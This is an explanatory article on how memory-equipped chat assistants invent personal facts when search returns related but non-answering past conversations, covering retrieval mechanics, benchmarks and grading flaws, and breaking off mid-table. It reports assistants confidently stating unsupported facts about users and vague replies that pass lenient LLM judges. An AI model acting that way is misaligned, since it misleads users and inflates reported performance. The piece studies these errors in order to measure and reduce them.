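# How Irrelevant Retrieved Context Leads AI Assistants to Invent Answers

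## How a chat assistant uses past conversations

A chat assistant with long-term memory can use a user's earlier conversations to answer a new question. The assistant is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. What it writes depends on its training and on the prompt, the text it receives at that moment. Developers therefore save earlier conversations and copy parts of them into later prompts. Those parts can concern the right subject but lack the answer, and the assistant then sometimes states, as fact, something about the user that no conversation supports. This error is called confabulation.

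In a hypothetical case, a user who has talked to an assistant for some months asks, "What hobby did I tell you I took up in the spring?" None of their earlier conversations mentions one. The assistant's search returns a chat in which the user wanted help with a gift for their sister, a pottery class, and the assistant replies, "You took up pottery."

The saved chats mention pottery, but nothing in them connects it to the user as a hobby. The gift chat is a distractor, an item that looks related to the question but does not help answer it. In *MemConflict*, Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) plant similar distractors in simulated chat histories. Each is true of another person or thing in the user's life but false, or at least unsupported, of the user. The gift voucher for the sister's class is if anything a weaker clue than these, because it does not show that even the sister has taken up pottery.

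### From the saved chat to the reply

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, divide the work of such an assistant into indexing, retrieval and reading.

Indexing is the step in which the system saves material from each session to a memory store. A session is one conversation between user and assistant, and its messages are called turns. Whole sessions are awkward units because people change subjects, so many systems split them into smaller pieces, such as a single user message with its reply, a chunk of fixed length, or a one-sentence fact. Wu and colleagues describe the store as a list of key-value pairs. The value is the text the system later gives the model, and the key is the text the system compares with the question when it searches. The two are often the same, but a system can also add a short extracted fact to the key, such as "user's sister: pottery class as a gift", and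 still return the original exchange as the value.

A computer cannot compare meanings directly, so a second, smaller model turns each key into an embedding. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* defines an embedding as a vector (a list of numbers) whose distance from another vector measures how related the two texts are. In *Beyond the Context Window*, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) built a system in which every vector has 1,536 numbers.

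When the question arrives, the same embedding model converts it too, and retrieval begins. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

Here q is the vector of the question and m the vector of a stored item. The product q · m multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Dividing by the lengths |q| and |m| makes the score depend only on the angle between the vectors. The score is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula doesn't measure whether m answers q. *Keep It InMind* (2026) notes that a memory store "returns what resembles the query it receives", so a question about a new hobby can retrieve a chat about a beginners' class even if that chat doesn't help answer it.

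The system then sorts the stored items by score and keeps the best k, a step called top-k retrieval. Designers choose k. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit take the top 20 short facts, while a system that stores long chunks may take one or two. In its plain form, top-k retrieval returns k items even if the best of them is a poor match, and if a new user's store holds fewer than k items, it returns them all. An empty result would be the clearest sign that the history has nothing on the subject, but unless the designer adds a minimum score, the search returns one only when the store itself is empty. Some systems add a reranker after the search, a second model that reorders or filters the results.

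In the last stage, reading, the system assembles a prompt from instructions, the retrieved items (usually with their dates) and the question. A language model, here called the answer model, reads the prompt and writes the reply. In the pottery case, the question is worded as if there is a hobby to name, and the prompt contains only one activity that would fit. The search doesn't label the gift chat as evidence or a distractor, so the answer model has to work that out from the text.

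### Three designs

The simplest memory system does no searching; it keeps every session and puts the entire history into each prompt. This would be hopeless for a company's document archive, but as Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025) point out in *Convomem Benchmark*, a chat history starts from zero and grows with each conversation, so early on there is little to send. As the history grows, it can exceed the amount of text the model accepts at once. It also becomes more expensive, because providers charge for the text a model reads. Some give a discount on text they have recently processed, but the user still pays for the whole history again with every question. Since there is no search, the evidence always reaches the model, though the model may still overlook it in a long prompt. This design doesn't reduce distractors either, because the answer model receives every past session, including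 the pottery chat.

Other systems store the original wording of each turn, embed it, and fetch the pieces closest to the question. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which engineers first used with documents and encyclopedias, applied to a person's chats. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) compares its own system with a version of RAG that cuts the history into chunks of between 128 and 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and retrieves the one or two most similar to the question. Keeping the original wording gives the answer model the fact that the class was for the sister, unless a cut falls between "a pottery class" and "for my sister".

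The remaining design searches over extracted facts, and Mem0 is a well-known example. After each exchange, Mem0 gives a language model the newest pair of messages, a running summary of the conversation and some recent messages (ten, in the configuration that Chhikara and colleagues tested). The model picks out facts worth keeping. For each new fact, Mem0 retrieves the ten most similar stored facts, and the model chooses one of four operations: add the new fact, update an old one with it, delete an old one that it contradicts, or do nothing. When the user asks a question, Mem0 searches only the stored facts.

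The result is short and quick to read, but producing it adds another step that can fail between the user's words and the reply. *SelfMem* (2026) lists what can go wrong with Mem0: the extraction can leave out relevant information, the system can merge facts incorrectly, or the search can fail to return the needed fact. The answer model cannot check for these errors because it does not see the original conversation. If the extractor had reduced the gift chat to "user is interested in pottery classes", the memory would not mention the sister, and the answer model could not recover that detail from the prompt, even with careful reading.

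Commercial assistants mix these designs. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of them extract facts but skip the search, instead putting every stored fact in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message. This works while the set of facts is short. According to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude can search past chats with RAG and separately saves memories, sorted by topic, as the user talks. ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of saved memories, many of them written on the user's instruction. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process now synthesizes its memory from many conversations.

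None of these products is guaranteed to recall everything. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that memory does not retain every detail and that ChatGPT searches past conversations only when doing so is likely to improve the reply. So an assistant can also miss a fact because it didn't search for it.

### Why personal facts are different

If the same search had failed on the question "What is the capital of Mongolia?", the user might never have noticed. The model would have answered from parametric knowledge, which is what it retains from training, and would probably have been right. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests this kind of knowledge in one of its benchmarks, which accepts only questions whose answers Wikipedia supports, on the grounds that models were likely trained on that material.

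Unless the user is a public figure, the model's training data contains nothing about them. If the retrieved text doesn't include the hobby a user took up in the spring, the model has no other source for it. The model has learned which hobbies people commonly take up, such as running, baking sourdough and pottery. This lets it make a guess that sounds natural, but doesn't help make the guess correct.

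Without evidence, the only correct reply is to abstain by saying that the information is not available. Some designers make this a rule. *Drawing on Memory* (2026) requires an agent that finds nothing to answer "I don't have that information stored", and forbids it from filling in a user's own experiences from general knowledge. This rule does not cover the pottery case, because the search did find something. It must also apply when the retrieved items are on the subject but do not answer the question.

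An assistant can use general knowledge to answer other questions about a user. If asked whether the sister might enjoy a ceramics museum, it can reasonably combine the gift chat with common sense. For open questions like this, *MemStrata* (2026) instructs the model that it may use relevant general knowledge, but must keep inference distinct from explicit fact and "not invent missing personal facts". The hobby question asks what the user told the assistant, so answering it requires a record of the user saying it. Without one, the assistant can abstain and still mention related information, as in "I can't find that you mentioned a hobby, though we did discuss a pottery class for your sister", which is more useful than a bare refusal.

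### Missed evidence and absent evidence

In a slightly altered version of the constructed case, the user did mention taking up birdwatching in one session, but that session ranked just below the top k. The search returns the same gift chat as before, so the prompt is identical and the answer model cannot tell the two cases apart. Someone with the full history could see that the evidence is absent in the original case, where "I have no record of that" is true, and that the system missed it in the altered one. Abstaining is still the best the answer model can do with that prompt, but it disappoints the user, who remembers the conversation. A better search would fix only the altered case.

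*MemFail* (2026) gives an example of missed evidence. A memory store contains enough to establish that a woman named Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The model is asked whether she would write one from a distant coastal resort. The search returns a vaguer memory, that she writes "during certain visits to places", and the model answers "Maybe" when the right answer is no. For absent evidence, Pakhomov and colleagues write conversations that discuss a subject but never give the detail the user later asks for. For example, the user mentions John's department and the month he joined the company, then later asks for his phone number.

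Extraction can make it hard to tell whether evidence is absent or was missed, because a fact the extractor dropped is missing from the store but still in the history. In *MemAudit*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by checking whether a simulated user disclosed a fact, whether the system stored it, and whether the search retrieved it. To separate storage failures from search failures, they read the memory twice, once in full and once through the system's own top-5 search. A fact that appears only in the full reading was stored but not retrieved. If it appears in neither, they check the transcript to see whether the user ever disclosed it. Only a fact that the user never disclosed counts as absent evidence in the sense used here. In the other cases, the evidence existed but the system failed to store or retrieve it.

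An assistant in the middle of a conversation has no such audit to consult, and the most it can do is estimate. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, work out the odds for software agents that search old records for a missing detail before they trouble a person with a question. Let p be the probability that the detail is in the records at all, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. By Bayes' rule, after k failed searches (k is now a count of attempts) the probability that it is there falls to

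p(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.5 and α = 0.8. One failed search lowers the probability from 50% to about 17%, and a second lowers it to about 4%. At some point, it is better for the agent to ask the user than to keep searching.

Two of the model's assumptions don't suit a chat assistant. Wang and colleagues assume that the agent can detect whether a search has succeeded, but top-k retrieval returns k items whether or not any are relevant, and the agent can mistake a distractor for a relevant result. They also treat repeated searches as independent, but the same query to the same store will normally produce the same ranking. A second search is therefore informative only if the query changes, and finding the right change can be hard. In an example from *Keep It InMind*, a user with a cat asks about lilies, which are poisonous to cats. Queries about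 lilies and danger do not retrieve the fact that the user has a cat. The query "does the user keep a cat?" does, but writing it requires already suspecting that cats are the problem.

It might help to judge whether a memory store covers a query before searching it. *Knowing the Store* (2026) calls this the coverage judgment and likens it to what psychologists call the feeling of knowing, a person's sense that they know an answer before it comes to mind. A system with only top-k retrieval skips this judgment and ranks the gift chat first because nothing else in the store is closer to the query.

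## Telling an invented answer from other memory errors

A grader who has the user's whole history can check whether the history contains the answer and whether the reply gives one. The table shows the results of both checks for the original pottery case and for the altered one, in which the search misses a chat about birdwatching.

| Reply | Original case: no hobby in the history | Altered case: birdwatching in the history |
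|---|---|---|
| "You took up pottery." | Confabulated | Confabulated |
| "You took up birdwatching." | Confabulated | Correct |
| "I have no record of that." | Correct abstention | Omission |

An assistant makes an omission when it leaves out, or declines to give, information that the history contains. Abstention is correct only when the information is missing from the history, so the same words get two different grades in the bottom row.

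A reply is confabulated if nothing in the history supports it, even if it happens to be true. If a user took up birdwatching but never told the assistant, a reply that names birdwatching would be true but still confabulated. A reply in the "Correct" cell is supported by the history but is still a guess, because the search missed the birdwatching session. A grader who sees only the reply will give it full marks. Such lucky guesses should be rare for hobbies but more common for questions with few possible answers, such as whether the user owns a car.

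Hedged replies are harder to classify. "You may have taken up pottery" doesn't state a fact, but it still makes a baseless suggestion. *Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory* (2026) uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answers, with a scale from 0 to 3. On a trick question, a reply that presents the wrong answer as true scores 0, and one that is uncertain but does not clearly reject the premise scores 1. A grader limited to "right" and "wrong" would have to count the hedged reply as one or the other.

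### When the retrieved text is enough

The table compares replies with the full history. To judge whether the answer model made good use of its prompt, a grader also needs to know whether the retrieved text could have answered the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, give a formal definition. Let Q be the question and C the context, meaning the retrieved text:

(Q, C) has sufficient context if and only if there exists an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C.

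"Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to the question, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. Joren and colleagues also require the context to contain all the information needed for a definitive answer. If the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, the context is insufficient. Without this requirement, the definition might include the gift chat, because pottery is a plausible hobby.

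Their test cases show how strict this is. Suppose the question is where Bob was born, and the context says only that his mother was born in New York. That is insufficient because the reader would have to supply a missing connection. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Like the first version, the gift chat is insufficient because it lacks a connection, in this case between the sister and the user.

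In another case, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context places Ali in Paris. Most readers would answer France, but there is also a Paris in Texas, so Joren and colleagues count the context as insufficient. If the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, France is almost certain and the context is sufficient. This standard is stricter than the one people use in ordinary conversation. It is useful for a memory assistant because assuming that the user probably meant themselves can lead the assistant to mistake a sister's class for the user's hobby.

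Checking whether the answer's words appear in the text is a weaker test. Joren and colleagues found that it matched human labels on 81% of 115 question-context pairs. A chat about a neighbour's birdwatching contains the right word for the altered case, but doesn't establish anything about the user.

The definition of sufficiency doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a system can apply it during a live conversation, when no answer key is available. This also means that context can be sufficient but wrong. Suppose the extractor had turned the gift chat into the stored fact "user took up pottery in the spring". That fact would fully answer the hobby question. An answer model that repeated it would be using its prompt correctly, but the reply would still be confabulated because no conversation supports it. Sufficiency therefore has to be checked against both the retrieved text and the original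 history, since only the history is sufficient in the altered case and only the retrieved text is sufficient in the case of the false stored fact.

### Other names for the errors

Published studies classify these errors differently. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates factuality errors, which are wrong answers to questions the conversation contained enough evidence to answer, from unverifiability errors, which are answers given when the evidence was insufficient and the model should have abstained. "You took up pottery" is therefore an unverifiability error in the original case and a factuality error in the altered one.

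Ha and colleagues labeled each error by comparing the question, the correct answer and the system's answer with the retrieved text, the complete memory store and the original conversation. Fixed rules assigned the error to the earliest stage that had failed, and a language model, GPT-5.2, then chose a finer label within that stage. Human checkers agreed with 93% of the finer labels.

*Conversational Hallucination Drift*, a paper by Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), sorts memory errors into four types: commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. Three annotators labelled a system's answers to all 500 questions in LongMemEval. Their agreement was 0.91 by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An omission is an honest signal that retrieval failed. In the paper's results, confabulation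 occurs even when the correct answer is already in the text the model has loaded.

Different studies can give the same error different labels. If the search had returned both the birdwatching session and the gift chat, and the model had still answered "pottery", Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya would call the error a confabulation, a type they describe as resistant to better retrieval. Ha and colleagues would call it a factuality error. It is also a confabulation in the sense used here, because the history does not support "pottery", but it is not the central case, in which there was nothing to find. A confabulation rate from one taxonomy therefore can't be compared with an unverifiability rate from another. The four-type study also tested only one weak system, built on the model Qwen3-32B, which answered just 24.9% of the questions correctly. The high kappa means that the annotators could apply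 the labels consistently, but a stronger system might make a different mixture of errors.

An assistant can also misuse a memory without inventing anything. If the user asks for help with a tax form and the assistant mentions the sister's pottery class, the statement is true and the user did say it, but it doesn't belong in the reply. Pulipaka and colleagues call it cross-domain leakage when irrelevant memories from one area of life inappropriately influence a reply about another. They found a median failure rate of 53% across 18 models.

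This number measures leakage, not confabulation, in cases designed to make models fail, so it doesn't estimate how often leakage happens in everyday use. Pulipaka and colleagues generated their 200 leakage samples with a search procedure that rewarded combinations of memories and questions for making models fail. They then tested the most effective samples on other models and dropped those that affected only weaker ones. Each test put between 4 and 16 memories directly into the system prompt, and a judge scored the replies from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as a failure. Models often used a memory they should have ignored in these cases. Leakage and confabulation may well share that weakness, but avoiding leakage requires a model to leave out a true fact, whereas avoiding confabulation requires it to notice that a fact is missing.

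### Building questions that have no answer

A benchmark can detect the central kind of confabulation only if some of its questions have no answer in the history. Wu and colleagues created 30 of LongMemEval's 500 questions for this purpose by changing a detail in ordinary questions so that the history no longer answered them. The public results site for Hindsight, a memory system, shows two of these. One asks what the user baked for their uncle's birthday party, when the user had mentioned baking only for a niece's. Hindsight correctly abstained and added that the niece's cake was lemon and blueberry. The other asks how many engineers the user leads in a new role as Software Engineer Manager. The user had described the role as Senior Software Engineer, and Hindsight answered that the team had five engineers. Its answer gave the right job title but didn't point out that the question had the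 wrong one.

Wu and colleagues label all 30 questions "false premise," but the two examples differ. The first is unanswerable because the history doesn't mention baking for the uncle, so a good reply says that the information is missing. In the second, the history contradicts the job title in the question, so a good reply corrects the title.

Apart from a few evidence sessions, each LongMemEval history is padding. To write an evidence session, a language model simulates a user who mentions the fact in passing, for example by asking about car insurance instead of announcing a new car. Human editors then check and revise the session. Wu and colleagues insert these sessions at random among unrelated ones. Some of the unrelated sessions are simulated around other, non-conflicting facts about a user, and others come from public collections of chats with AI assistants. The standard short version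 has about 115,000 tokens per question, and the long version has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens. Because the padding avoids conflicts, most of it is unlikely to mislead a model. The text that can mislead it in an abstention question is the near miss, such as the niece's cake.

Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) objects that the short version of LongMemEval fits entirely into the prompt of most current models, so it tests reading more than memory. This matters less for confabulation, because the near miss reaches the answer model with or without a search. A bigger problem is that the benchmark has only 30 abstention questions. At a true rate of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points in either direction. *When Does Selection Replace Extraction* (2026) reports correct abstention on 70.0% of these questions with one retrieval method and 63.3% with another,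 a difference of two questions.

LongMemEval grades mainly the final answer, which doesn't reveal where a false answer came from. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests three operations separately: extracting facts, updating them and answering questions. Its long simulated conversations come with 3,467 questions and annotations of about 15,000 facts that a memory system should store or change. It tests after each session instead of once at the end, so an error shows up close to where it entered. In one example, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their earlier dislike, but the system stores "Dislikes parrots". A test of final answers alone might miss this error until a question about parrots came up, and even then couldn't show whether the extraction or the answering had failed. Six of the nine people behind HaluMem work at MemTensor,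 a company that builds memory software, which is a possible conflict of interest when the benchmark is used to compare products.

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, rework the shorter of HaluMem's two datasets so that they can ask about the same fact repeatedly. They question each system about 20 simulated users at eight moments as the history grows, which produces 15,422 questions. The questions draw on 835 "knowledge points", of which 635 are real facts about the users. The other 200 test how systems handle missing or conflicting evidence. Half are used for boundary probes, which ask about something the user never mentioned, and half for conflict probes, which contain a false premise.

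Long and colleagues count correct refusals on boundary probes separately from correct resolutions of conflict probes. In the pottery case, the original hobby question would be a boundary probe, and "When does my brother's pottery class start?" might be a conflict probe. If the assistant replies to the second question with "I have no record of that", it has invented nothing, but the user still believes the voucher was for a brother. Some systems in the study were good at declining but bad at correcting, which a single accuracy score would not have shown.

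### Are LoCoMo's adversarial questions answerable?

The largest of these sets of trick questions is in LoCoMo, from *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Its conversations are between two simulated people, not a user and an assistant. Language models play the two speakers, each with a persona and a timeline of life events, and human annotators correct the conversations for consistency. The version that most researchers use has ten conversations, averaging 27.2 sessions and about 16,600 tokens each, according to *AMA* (2026). *MemMark* (2026) counts 1,986 questions, including 446 in a category called adversarial. If those 446 test abstention, LoCoMo has about fifteen times as many such questions as LongMemEval.

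Many researchers leave out LoCoMo's unanswerable questions. Chhikara and colleagues dropped the category when they tested Mem0, saying that it had no ground-truth answers and that systems were expected to recognize the questions as unanswerable. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) excludes it because most of the systems it compares do not support such questions, and *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) excludes it because the questions are not part of the standard comparison. That leaves 1,540 questions, all of which are supposed to have answers. A system that never abstains loses no points on these for failing to abstain, so the usual LoCoMo score barely measures whether a system invents answers when evidence is absent.

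Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, kept the category but interpreted it differently. They write that its items "are not unanswerable questions" and that the reference answers are ordinary statements, often long paraphrases of something a speaker said. They think the category tests whether a system preserves the speaker's wording. Their system, which stores extracted facts, scored 35.9% on it, and a baseline that retrieves the original text scored 50.4%.

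The structure of the dataset suggests the opposite. EvalScope's *LoCoMo*, the documentation for a testing tool that uses the official question file, shows two fields in each record, "answer" and "adversarial_answer". Its sample record is a normal question about a date, with the date in the first field and nothing in the second. The grading instructions in *Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory* describe the adversarial answer as the wrong one. In *Add Gemini 2.5 support and robust answer key handling*, the programmer codelion (2025) proposes changing LoCoMo's public code to accept either field, partly to handle records in which one is missing. This fits Chhikara and colleagues' complaint that the category had no ground truth, since the text it does provide is a wrong answer meant to mislead.

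LoCoMo's original scoring rule is consistent with this. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) follows Maharana and colleagues in giving a reply to an adversarial question 1 point if it contains "no information available" and 0 otherwise. EvalScope also describes LoCoMo's own method for this category as refusal scoring. A wording test would not give full marks to a reply that says there is no information.

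The most likely explanation is that Edogun and colleagues' software read the adversarial answer as the correct one. Their published examples are consistent with this. When asked what Jon's tattoo symbolizes, their system replied "No information available", and the judge marked it wrong because the reference answer was "Freedom and expressing himself through dance". In another example, the reference answer describes a family camping trip with roasted marshmallows. Their system replied that Caroline did not go camping with her family, and was also marked wrong. An ordinary question about the same two speakers asks when Melanie, the other speaker, plans to go camping, so the trip was probably Melanie's. The adversarial questions take something true of one speaker and ask about it as if it were true of the other, as in the pottery case.

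If that is right, the two scores on this category measure how often each system gave the false answer the question invited, and the baseline's 14.6-point lead means it did worse. The fact-based system's lower score doesn't show that it was good at abstaining. Edogun and colleagues report that it declined to answer 16.6% of the adversarial questions, while the baseline declined 16.8%. They add that a different rule for recognizing a refusal would have put the figure at 3.6%. Their results on the other four categories are unaffected.

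The objection to the word "unanswerable" is fair. The history often contains a great deal about the subject of an adversarial question, but about a different person from the one named, so the most helpful reply would be a correction. The original rule would give "Caroline did not go camping with her family" a 0 because, although it rejects the premise, it doesn't contain the phrase "no information available". Scores are also hard to reproduce. In the discussion of the proposed code change, codelion reported 95.1% on the adversarial questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and another user reported 83.4% for the same model. The 446 questions therefore test abstention, or more exactly the refusal of a false attribution, and a score on them is hard to interpret without the scoring rule.

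### What a lenient judge does to a score

Most of the newer studies replace fixed phrases with an LLM judge, which can recognize a correct answer in different words but can also accept a wrong one. Penfield Labs wrote deliberately wrong answers to LoCoMo's 1,540 ordinary questions and had GPT-4o mini judge them, using the same settings and instructions as published evaluations. The judge caught about 89% of the answers that contained a specific error, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.81% of the vague answers that stayed on the right topic and missed every detail.

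The effect on a score is simple to work out. Let a be the share of answers that are really correct and f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts every correct answer, the reported score is

S = a + f(1 − a)

A system that gets half the questions right will score 81% if all its errors are vague (f = 0.63) and about 56% if they are all specific (f = 0.11). Rankings become unreliable when systems make different kinds of errors, because f then differs between them. If f is the same for two systems, the better one still scores higher, although a real gap of 10 points shrinks to less than 4 when f is 0.63. Penfield Labs' conclusion that score differences smaller than the judge's error rate cannot be interpreted is therefore too strong.

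This can reward a model for giving a vague reply instead of admitting that it found nothing. In the altered pottery case, "I have no record of that" is an omission, and a judge comparing it with "birdwatching" should mark it wrong. "You took up something to do in your free time" contains no more information, but it might well pass because it is on topic. The judge would probably mark "You took up pottery" wrong, and it correctly penalizes specific inventions most of the time.

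Better judging is possible. Wu and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each type of question in LongMemEval and found that their judge, GPT-4o, agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. Long and colleagues had a second model re-grade a sample of 200 probes. Such checks are reassuring about typical answers, but an average can hide leniency towards an error that is rare in the sample. Penfield Labs tests for this leniency directly by giving the judge answers known to be wrong.

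None of these checks helps if the answer key is wrong. Edogun and colleagues used a judge from a different model family, hid which system had written each answer, and repeated the analysis with a measure that counts shared words. The judge and the word measure agreed, but both compared replies with the same references, so they would also have agreed if those references were the bait. The 1,540 ordinary questions have faulty keys too. Penfield Labs found 99 errors, 24 of which attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. One key requires the answer "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption reads "a red sports car". The car's name comes from a search term that the dataset's creators used to find a stock photo. A memory system is not given that term, so it could be marked correct only if it invented the name or a lenient judge accepted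 another answer.

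## Why search returns conversations that do not hold the answer

In the original pottery case the history holds no answer, yet the search returns the gift chat. This follows from the definition of top-k retrieval. Let M be the memory store, and let cos(q, m) again be the cosine similarity between the question q and a stored item m. The search returns

R = argmax over S ⊆ M with |S| = k of Σ cos(q, m), summed over the items m in S

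The search returns the k items most similar to the query, where k is fixed in advance. Only the order of the scores matters, so the search would return the same items if every score were halved.

The score measures how close two texts are in subject. A text that repeats the question gets the maximum score of 1, because its vector points the same way as the question's, but it contains no answer. If the user asked about the hobby last week and the assistant replied that it had no record, the system may have saved that exchange, and that exchange would probably rank first when the user asked again. A remark such as "Saw two goldfinches this morning, so the binoculars were worth it" is evidence of a hobby, but it may rank lower because it doesn't mention hobbies, spring or taking anything up. Developers often train embedding models on pairs of questions and answering passages, which helps, but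 the model still computes the two vectors separately, and no step checks whether one text answers the other.

### Why a minimum score does not solve it

One remedy is to discard weak matches. Suppose, with made-up scores, that the gift chat scores 0.62 against the hobby question, a chat about spring craft ideas for a niece scores 0.58, a chat about a colleague's running club scores 0.49, and everything else in the store scores below 0.40. In the altered case, the store also contains the session in which the user mentions birdwatching, which scores 0.55.

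With k = 2, the search returns the gift chat and the craft chat in both cases and misses the birdwatching session. With k = 4, it finds that session, along with all three distractors. The table shows the effect of keeping k = 4 and adding a minimum score.

| Minimum score | Original case: no hobby in the history | Altered case: birdwatching at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Three distractors | Evidence and three distractors |
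| 0.52 | Two distractors | Evidence and two distractors |
| 0.60 | Gift chat | Gift chat, evidence lost |
| 0.65 | Nothing | Nothing, evidence lost |

The minimum must be above 0.62 to return nothing in the original case and at most 0.55 to keep the evidence in the altered case, so no single minimum works for both.

More generally, let d be the highest score of any distractor on an unanswerable question, and e the lowest score of any needed evidence on an answerable one. A cutoff t handles every question correctly only if d < t ≤ e, which requires d < e. A single close distractor or a single indirect remark can break this condition. When it fails, a cutoff can still remove a lot of irrelevant text, but the designer has to choose between letting in more distractors and losing more evidence.

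The spread of the scores might say more than their height. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreCoMem*, describe a memory system that computes

ρ = 1 − H / log k, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is item i's share of the total score, and ρ is close to 1 when one item has nearly all of the total and 0 when all items score the same. Zhong and colleagues' system uses ρ to decide how readily to revise stored beliefs, because they consider a search with no clear winner unreliable. For the made-up scores above 0.40, ρ is about 0.004 in the original case and 0.003 in the altered one. These values would correctly show that neither search has a clear winner, but not which search had found the evidence. The system's scores also include word overlap, topic and a confidence weight, so they may be more spread out than plain cosine similarities.

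### How the right session gets missed

Tao and colleagues tested how often six memory systems retrieve the memory that supports the correct answer. Their benchmark has 12 simulated users with about 52 sessions each, and every question concerns a fact that has competing versions in the history. Averaged over three kinds of conflict, the supporting memory was among the first three results for 67% of questions with the best system, MemOS, and 44% or less with the two weakest, Mem0 and LangMem. Zhiyu Li, one of the researchers, is also listed first on the paper that introduced MemOS. The misses include cases where a system had lost the fact before the search began, and everyday questions with no competing versions may be easier.

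Search misses some answers because of how the question is worded. When Tao and colleagues rephrased their questions to avoid naming the fact they were after, the share of questions with the right memory in the top three fell for all six systems, by between 0.6 and 5.4 percentage points. The histories stayed the same, so the wording must have caused this modest drop. A conversation may also reveal the answer only indirectly. In LongMemEval, a user may reveal a new car only by asking about insurance, so a question about recent purchases has little in common with the session that answers it.

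A session's length also affects whether search finds it. If the system makes one vector for a whole session, forty turns about a tax return and one about birdwatching produce a vector that is mostly about tax. *MemFail*, which tests memory systems on tasks built to expose particular failures, reports that large stored memories hurt retrieval when a question needs several separate preferences. Its explanation is that the extra material "pollutes" the embeddings. Tao and colleagues lengthened their histories with unrelated questions and answers, and all six systems then found the right memory less often. They put some of the new turns into existing sessions and others into new ones, so the test combines the effect of longer sessions, whose vectors are less specific, with the effect of more sessions competing for the same few search results.

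Search can return facts about the wrong person because they can match a question in every other respect. "My sister signed up for pottery" and "I signed up for pottery" differ by only a few words. Tao and colleagues added about 33 such facts to each history, choosing ones that resembled the fact in question and placing them between the sessions that mentioned it. Removing them improved both retrieval and final answers for all six systems. So these distractors do harm before the answer model runs, by taking places in the search results that the evidence could have had.

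In a related *MemFail* task, the store doesn't contain the answer. For example, it has a record of Yuki Tanaka's shellfish allergy, and the question is whether Noah Brooks eats shellfish. The right reply is that nothing is known about Brooks. All four memory systems did well, but with more retrieved items, the answer model sometimes said it didn't remember the person and then answered from someone else's habits. The mismatch between two full names is easy to notice. The pottery question lacks that clue because it uses only "I", and the gift chat is also written in the user's voice.

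A user can also mention something without saying it is true. "If I had a free spring, I'd take up pottery" would match the hobby question better than most true statements. Zhong and colleagues include traps like this in DiMoBench, five simulated dialogues of 350 turns in which a user's attitude slowly reverses. Every 30 turns they insert small talk or a hypothetical story that shares keywords with the topic, and they give some characters confusingly similar names. The overall scores reflect both the change of attitude and the traps, so they don't show how much hypothetical statements alone hurt performance.

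They also measured how often search misses and how accuracy differs when it does. Across four benchmarks, the stored belief that a new statement should have changed was missing from the top ten results in 5% to 11% of cases. Accuracy on the related questions was 16 to 22 points lower in those cases, though some of that gap may arise because hard-to-find beliefs also make for hard questions. This setting is favourable for search because the new statement shares a subject with the old one, as "I've gone off coffee" does with "I love coffee". A question that asks for a hobby without naming it is a much worse query.

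### When search finds only part of the evidence

Some questions need information from several sessions, and a search can miss any of them. If a question needs three sessions and the search finds each with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it finds all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

One task in *MemFail* stores two to five preferences in separate conversations, then asks a question that needs all of them. For example, a user who has mentioned a fedora, a beanie and a bucket hat on different occasions asks which hats to pack for a week of mixed weather. Most of the systems failed to retrieve all the preferences. Retrieving more results per search (a larger k) helped on this task, partly because a longer list is more likely to include the missing items by chance.

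Another task links facts in a chain. Carlos adores rainy afternoons, rainy afternoons prompt him to bake banana bread, and banana bread makes him post cheerful photos. The model must choose from five options what Carlos ends up doing on the afternoons he adores. In one recorded failure, the search returned the first fact and a memory about a different person who wears bright scarves on foggy mornings, and the model answered that Carlos backs up files. The fact about the photos shares almost nothing with the question except Carlos, so a single search by similarity is unlikely to rank it highly.

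Partial evidence is particularly easy to mistake for complete evidence. If a user asks how many hobbies they took up this year, and the search finds only two of the three, nothing in the prompt shows that one is missing. "Two" is then a natural answer, even though the full conversation history includes three.

### Smaller pieces, extra facts and dates

Wu and colleagues tested changes aimed at several of these causes, using the long version of LongMemEval, which has 500 sessions per question. They compared storing whole sessions with storing single rounds, each a user message and its reply, and also tried adding extracted facts to the search keys. They measured recall, the share of the labelled evidence that appears in the first 5 or 10 results.

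| Stored unit | Facts added to key | Recall, top 5 | Recall, top 10 | GPT-4o accuracy, top 5 | GPT-4o accuracy, top 10 |
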